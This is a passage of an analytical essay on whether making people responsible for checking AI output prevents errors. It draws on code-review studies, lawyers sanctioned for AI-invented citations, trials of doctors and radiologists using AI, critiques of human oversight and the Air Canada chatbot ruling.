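More review rounds don't necessarily mean that reviewers catch more errors. AI code might take more rounds because it contains more faults to discuss, or because its author is less able to answer questions about it. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-labelled changes drew more comments but no more rounds. The researchers take this as a sign that reviewers were paying more attention, not that authors had more to correct. Reviewers might also have commented more because they had trouble understanding the code.

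### Developers who read every line

Code review records can't show how people read code on their own screens, so researchers have asked them. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly software engineers, who used AI coding assistants. Of these, 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, 45% said they read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% said they skimmed it or ran it immediately.

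All but one respondent (99.1%) had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. So at least 28 of the 29 who said they read every line had too, though some may have started reading every line only afterwards.

The 99.1% figure is the share of surveyed developers who have ever accepted an AI error, not how often they do so. Someone who accepted one bug in two years counts the same as someone who accepts one every week, and nearly every programmer has also missed bugs in code that people wrote. The survey does show that accepting an AI error is common, so few developers probably still need a notice telling them that AI can be wrong.

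People who reported reading more carefully also reported accepting buggy code less often (a correlation of −0.53, on a scale from −1 for exactly opposite rankings to 1 for identical rankings). They were also less likely to say they accepted code because it "looks right" (−0.68).

Careful reading probably prevents some bugs, but other things could produce the same correlation. People who use AI for more of their work have more opportunities to accept a bug and less time to read each change. Experienced developers may both read more carefully and give the AI clearer instructions. Latif and colleagues also point out that some people are more conscientious than others, which could affect all their answers.

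Developers can only report the bugs they know about. Those who reread their code carefully may report more bugs than those who never look back at it, simply because they find more of their own mistakes. This would make careful reading look less useful than it is. Even if careful reading does prevent errors, the survey doesn't show that a reminder would make anyone do it.

About half of the developers with eight or more years of programming experience said they read every line, compared with between 10% and 13% of those with up to seven years. The more experienced developers may have learned from past failures, or they may do work in which mistakes are more serious.

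The researchers also watched 14 developers build a small application with their own AI tools, and partway through asked each one to explain, fix or change part of it. Developers who had written the relevant code or deliberately read it quickly found the right place, regardless of seniority, while some others couldn't find it. Two developers had typed very little but were just as quick, because their teams' shared instructions made the AI organise code in a way they already knew. Familiar code is easier to check, so such instructions may help reviewers more than reminders to be careful.

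### How developers choose what to check

Developers say they review code more carefully when it matters more. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Some said they let an agent work almost freely on a prototype but checked its changes to established software more strictly than they would a colleague's.

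One developer said of serious software, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." The developer explained that they expected to face colleagues in meetings who would rely on them to know the code. This is close to the kind of accountability that worked best in psychology experiments, but it is only one person's explanation.

When reading everything was too much work, some developers judged the agent's work by its plan and assumed it had followed the plan. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Developers doing either would miss the password-reset bug. The plan could correctly call for a 30-minute limit while the code applied the wrong units.

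The developers preferred to give the agent small tasks and review the results, and few watched it while it worked. When they asked the agent to fix a fault, they often felt they had to read everything again, because it might have changed something else. This rereading could be one reason for the extra review rounds in Zhong's data, and it adds to the work of rejecting AI code.

The cost of AI usage can also discourage developers from rejecting code. Latif and colleagues observed one developer who accepted code despite doubts about it because discarding it would have wasted the paid AI usage that produced it, saying, "I'll fix the code later if there is any bug."

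Feeling responsible may affect whether people use AI more than it affects how they check its work. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 Microsoft developers where they did and did not want AI in their work. The researchers sorted the written answers by how much independence each would give the AI. In 74% of the answers, AI would at most produce work that needed the developer's approval before taking effect.

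Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work. One developer objected that "marking my approval puts my name on it". The odds of being willing were 18% lower for each standard deviation increase in felt accountability. If a developer with average accountability had a 50% chance of being willing, one who felt a standard deviation more accountable would have about a 45% chance.

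Accountability was not clearly linked to whether developers would let AI act without their approval. If these preferences reflect behaviour, a responsibility reminder might reduce accepted AI errors mainly by making people use less AI code. The students who programmed with a partner also relied on AI less. But the survey covered developers' hopes for the next one to three years, and nobody checked how they actually worked or how many errors they caught.

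Developers were more willing to let AI work independently on testing, security and review than on writing code. Many still wanted the final say on reviews, but their willingness to give AI more independence there would make it easier for a busy company to replace human review with automated review.

### Who pays for the review

A contributor who doesn't check her own code saves time, but a colleague may then have to check it. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about this problem. They call the work a reviewer inherits "reviewability debt" when the contributor hasn't explained a change, tested it properly or agreed to look after it.

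Respondents did not reject AI-written pull requests on principle. They were more willing to review a change if it was limited in scope and came with an explanation of why the project needed it and evidence beyond passing the automated tests. They also wanted the contributor to answer questions and someone to remain responsible for the code after the merge. If these conditions were not met, they said they might postpone the change, inspect it more like an audit or reject it.

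This suggests that responsibility rules could save a team time even if the total number of bugs caught stays the same. Suppose an author can check a change in 10 minutes because she knows what she asked for, while a reviewer needs 30 minutes to work it out. If the author skips the check, she saves 10 minutes but the reviewer spends 30, so the team loses 20. A rule that makes her show evidence of her check before anyone reviews the change gives the work to the person who can do it fastest.

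Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects. About 78% of these policies allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Chen and others found that projects with explicit policies had more disclosure and richer discussion during review. But projects that adopt a policy may already care more about review, and richer discussion doesn't necessarily lead reviewers to catch more bugs.

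The survey asked reviewers what they would do in given situations, which may differ from what they actually do. For example, a reviewer who says she would reject an unexplained change may approve it when a colleague is waiting.

### Reports of a sign-off rule at Amazon

When AI-assisted work causes an outage, an obvious response is to require extra human approval. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts a March 2026 Financial Times report that Amazon was doing this after several failures of its online shop, including one in which customers couldn't check out or see prices. The newspaper described an email in which a senior executive planned to have more senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

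Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false. It attributed none of the incidents to AI-written code and only one to an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) also cites a Financial Times claim that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer series of incidents before someone deleted the reference.

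The sign-off rule is therefore disputed, and it can't serve as an example of a policy that worked or failed. Rogelberg's article appeared the day after the meeting about the outages, too early to report any effect.

In Amazon's version of the incident, the engineer's mistake was to accept advice, so a rule covering only AI-written code would not have applied. A senior engineer might have realized that the wiki was out of date, but only if the request for approval included the source of the advice.

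Senior engineers may catch more defects, since the more skilled programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed more of the silent ones. But senior engineers' time is limited. Suppose a company has 10 senior engineers reviewing the work of 40 less experienced ones, and each of the 40 opens 44 AI-assisted pull requests a month. Each senior engineer would have to approve 176 pull requests a month, or about eight every working day. At 15 minutes each, this would take two hours a day, and anyone who fell behind would have a strong reason to start approving without reading.

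A company that wanted to know whether the rule helped could introduce it in randomly chosen teams first and compare their outages and bugs with those of the other teams over several months.

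## Law and medicine, where a named person already answers for errors

Since long before AI, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has required lawyers in US federal courts to sign their filings. By signing, they certify that they made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law, and judges can fine those who didn't. If responsibility reminders work when real penalties back them up, lawyers should rarely submit court decisions invented by AI. These are among the easiest AI errors to catch, because anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a decision exists.

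### Mata v. Avianca

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two New York lawyers and their firm for citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Their client had sued over an alleged knee injury on a flight, and the airline argued that he had sued too late. One lawyer used ChatGPT to research the reply. He wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague of more than 25 years signed it under penalty of perjury.

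The signer reviewed the work before signing, but he read none of the cited decisions. He told the judge that he was "basically looking for a flow" and for large grammatical errors. The lawyer who wrote the reply searched for one of the decisions, couldn't find it, and kept relying on it. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. Some of the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* similarly misread evidence of a defect on the screen.

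The airline's lawyers reported the problem two weeks after the filing. When the judge asked for copies of the decisions, the two lawyers responsible for the filing submitted excerpts that were also fake, and the signer again looked the document over and signed it.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists the penalty as $5,000, shared between the two lawyers and the firm. They also had to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake decision. Castel based his finding of bad faith on the lawyers' "conscious avoidance" and false statements, and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the truth soon after the airline's challenge. The best-known penalty for unchecked AI output was therefore partly for covering it up.

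### More than 2,300 cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, a pace that would give about 200 by the end of December.

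Many of these cases don't involve lawyers at all. Langham (2026) gives a breakdown from July, after totals of only 11 cases in 2023 and 37 in 2024:

| | Cases | Self-represented people | Lawyers | Fines or other payments | Disciplinary referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2025** | 524 | 308 | 208 | 97 | 59 |
| **2026, to July** | 668 | 405 | 256 | 58 | 21 |

The pattern in Britain is similar. Lee (2026) classifies 64 of the 100 confirmed or suspected incidents in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* as involving people without a lawyer and 18 as involving lawyers or their firms. Lee warns that these figures describe the collection and don't show which group makes more errors.

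Judges can sanction people who represent themselves, but those people have no licence to lose. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that they also find checking harder because they lack access to commercial legal databases. Their cases therefore provide little evidence about whether professional responsibility prevents errors.

The hundreds of cases involving lawyers are more informative, because they show that some lawyers skip a simple check even when they have signed the filing, have a professional duty to check it and could be punished. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third was local counsel, a lawyer based in the area who assists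 a legal team from elsewhere. He said he had received the filing at the last minute, but he accepted responsibility for its errors and was not fined. He was formally as responsible as the others but had little time to check, like a senior engineer who has to approve eight changes a day.

Judges, like lawyers, have a duty to get the law right, but they can miss invented decisions too. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, describes a Georgia divorce case in which the trial court issued an order that the husband's lawyer had drafted and that relied on decisions that didn't exist. The appeals court suspected AI and fined the lawyer $2,500.

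### Why the count can't show whether sanctions work

Rodriguez argues that the growing number of cases shows Rule 11 does not deter lawyers enough. Some judges agree. One lawyer in Indiana filed briefs with invented citations on three occasions, and the judge concluded that penalties on other lawyers had "evidently failed to act as a deterrent."

But the number of recorded cases also depends on how many people use AI and how many errors courts notice. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private US firms said they used generative AI at work. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that the share of plaintiffs in federal civil cases who sued without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before generative AI became widely available to 16.94% afterwards.

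Opposing lawyers now have more reason to look for invented citations. Courts have criticised lawyers for failing to report the other side's fake citations, and in at least two cases judges refused to award them fees or other relief for this reason, according to the ABA Journal. A New York judge who had already ended a case over false AI citations ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who exposed them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Software also helps, and Charlotin has built an automated reference checker.

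These changes could make the number of cases rise even if sanctions worked well. Suppose the threat of sanctions led lawyers to check more carefully, while AI use grew and courts got better at noticing errors:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **AI-assisted filings** | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| **Share with an invented citation** | 5% | 2% |
| **Filings with an invented citation** | 500 | 1,000 |
| **Share of these that courts notice** | 20% | 50% |
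| **Recorded cases** | 100 | 500 |

The risk per filing would fall by more than half, but the database would show five times as many cases.

Successful checks also leave no trace. If a lawyer finds a fake decision in her draft and deletes it, no court will write about it. Some errors go unrecorded even after an opponent spots them. Under Rule 11, a party seeking sanctions must first give the other side 21 days to withdraw the faulty document. If the other side does so, the judge may never hear about the fake citation.

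The recent fall in cases doesn't show that sanctions have started to work either. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, which would reduce errors even if lawyers checked no more than before. Courts may also be missing more of the remaining errors. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a federal appeals court as saying in February that the problem now often involves false quotes or false statements of law. To find these, a lawyer has to read the real decision, which takes much longer than confirming that it exists. Other errors concern facts rather than law. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports a case in which ChatGPT invented police testimony. A citation checker wouldn't catch that, but someone who compared the brief with the trial record could.

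Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases of AI errors in court filings, all things considered. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, puts the US rate at about one documented error per 41,000 court cases filed since January 2023. Clio notes that this covers only errors somebody caught. The 40 million cases in the calculation also include many in which nobody used AI, so the figure greatly underestimates how often lawyers accept AI errors.

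A better test would check every citation in a random sample of filings, including citations that no opponent or judge questioned. Researchers could then compare similar courts with different penalties, or the same courts before and after a change in the rules. They would still need to know which lawyers used AI, and many lawyers might prefer not to say.

### Penalties and the cost of checking

According to Rodriguez, deterrence depends on how certain, severe and swift a punishment is. Individual fines in the federal cases Rodriguez collected ranged from $250 to $7,500. If a lawyer could otherwise bill $300 an hour, a two-hour check of a brief costs $600. If the only risk were a $5,000 fine, skipping the check would save money unless the chance of a fine was above 12%. Lawyers also risk their reputations and clients, so the real deterrent is stronger. But as AI models invent fewer court decisions,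 skipping the check is less likely to be punished and becomes more tempting.

Orders to pay the other side's costs can be much larger. In one Florida dispute, a lawyer had to pay $85,567.75 after misusing AI in four related cases. Rodriguez wants judges to be able to order such payments even when the judge raised the problem, and wants to abolish the 21-day period for withdrawing material invented by AI. Both changes would raise the expected cost of skipping a check, but abolishing the withdrawal period would also remove one reason for a lawyer to correct a mistake quickly.

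Courts can also make the duty more specific. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a new court rule that requires filers to verify that the cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited," which the signer can check.

For programmers, the legal cases are mostly useful as evidence of whether people check at all. A lawyer who searches for an invented decision will usually discover that it doesn't exist, but a developer who carefully reads the password-reset code may still miss the confused units. Responsibility should therefore work better against fake citations than against silent defects, though it doesn't prevent all fake citations.

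### Doctors who received faulty advice

Doctors also answer for their mistakes, and researchers have tested them with deliberately wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups of 22. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to work through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received advice without errors. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases.

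Doctors who received only sound advice scored an average of 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some faulty advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, more than chance alone would be likely to produce. The advice was faulty in three of the second group's six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the faulty advice lowered scores by about 28 points on each case it affected.

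Medical knowledge and 20 hours of training therefore didn't protect these doctors from bad advice. But every doctor in the trial had the training, so it may have prevented some errors that untrained doctors would have made. The trial also had no group working without AI, so we can't tell whether doctors with faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone. The cases were on paper, so no patient could be harmed and the doctors wouldn't have to explain their decisions later. The trial is good evidence that trained professionals can follow wrong AI advice, but it didn't test whether reminding them of their responsibility would help.

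### AI in Swedish breast screening

A much larger trial with real patients had a better result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. With AI, the system first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images for the radiologists.

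The researchers then counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due:

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancers found at screening** | 338 | 262 |
| **Interval cancers** | 82 | 93 |
| **Share found at screening** | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI found a larger share of the cancers than those without it and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI cut their reading workload by 44%, because most mammograms needed only one reader.

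The two groups were almost the same size. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the extra cancers would probably have gone unnoticed until the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Finding a cancer earlier can still be valuable, but the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% doesn't mean that AI prevented the same proportion of dangerous misses.

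Radiologists were responsible for their decisions in both groups, so the trial can't show what responsibility contributed. The AI changed which mammograms got a second reader, where the radiologists looked and how many images each of them had to read. The trial didn't test these changes separately, and any of them could have helped. For example, cancers were much more common among the mammograms that scored 10 than in screening as a whole, which may have reduced the radiologists' tendency to miss rare targets.

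The result also doesn't contradict the Pakistani trial. Qazi and colleagues made the AI wrong in half of one group's cases to see how doctors would respond, while the Swedish trial measured the combined performance of radiologists and an AI system that made mistakes at its usual rate. People and an AI can perform well together even if the people often accept the AI's errors, as long as the AI makes few errors and catches enough of what people would have missed.

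A software company could copy the Swedish design by having an AI score each change for risk and sending the riskiest ones to two reviewers. At the company He and colleagues studied, human review also became less common as AI review spread, but nobody ran a trial to find out which changes could safely go without it. To check whether the low-risk scores were right, the company would also need an equivalent of interval cancers, such as a record of which approved changes caused an incident over the following two years.

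### Does responsibility prevent errors or just move the blame?

Critics of human oversight argue that its main effect can be to decide who gets blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person nearest to an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame for failures they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

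One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a control room light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. Operators misunderstood the situation and made it worse, and much of the early blame fell on them. Reminding them beforehand that they were responsible for the reactor would not have made the light show the valve's actual position.

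In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight, and concluded from research on human behaviour that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and avoid responsibility for them. He proposes instead that agencies first be required to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review and reject that justification.

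This criticism fits some of the cases better than others. The signer in *Mata* is hard to call a scapegoat, because his opponents told him of the problem nearly four weeks before the judge stepped in and he could have searched for the decisions himself. The Delaware lawyer who got the brief at the last minute comes closer to being one, as would a developer whose employer expects her to approve dozens of AI-written changes a day and then blames her for the one that fails. They differ in whether they had enough time, information and authority to find the error and stop it.

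The main reply to Elish and Green is that somebody has to answer to the people an error harms. A chatbot can't pay compensation or lose a licence. In one Oklahoma case that Rodriguez describes, the defendants' lawyers ran up $23,495.90 in fees and costs because of filings with invented material. If nobody had been responsible, the defendants would have had to pay that themselves. Someone who has to pay for errors also has a reason to prevent them, for example by buying a citation checker or hiring another reviewer.

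That reason is strongest for whoever controls the budget and the workload, usually an employer rather than an individual reviewer. Rule 11 partly reflects this by normally making a law firm share responsibility for a violation by one of its lawyers. Castel applied that rule to the firm in *Mata*, and the Oklahoma judge ordered the opposing law firms to repay the defendants. A firm that might have to pay can give its lawyers more time to check, while a lawyer who faces the fine alone may only be able to work longer hours.

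Holding individuals responsible can even make their decisions worse. In the radiology experiment on accountability, readers raised more false alarms when the AI's wrong result would stay in the patient's file. So the reply supports holding someone responsible for errors, but it doesn't establish that this should always be the last person to approve the work.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A company that provides an AI can still be responsible for its errors even if users have a duty to check its answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards, but its answer linked to a page on the airline's website that said he couldn't.

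Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on that page. It also suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments, holding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and customers had no reason to know that one page was more reliable than another. Air Canada had to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

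According to Blanchard and colleagues, responsibility in both this decision and the sanctions against lawyers seems to depend on how the organisation or professional verified the AI's output, and a warning that the AI could be wrong offers limited protection. Article 14 of the EU AI Act similarly gives the companies that build high-risk systems their own duties, in addition to those of the people who oversee those systems.

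The decision has limited reach because it comes from a small claims tribunal, whose rulings don't bind other courts, and because Moffatt was a traveller with no professional duty to verify what an airline told him. A company that uses a coding assistant has accepted terms like GitHub's, which make the user responsible for testing the output, and it employs people who can run the tests. A court might well hold it to those terms. But if the company puts faulty AI code into a product, *Moffatt* suggests that its customers can hold it responsible, whatever its contract with the toolmaker says. The company would then have a financial reason to find out whether its review works.
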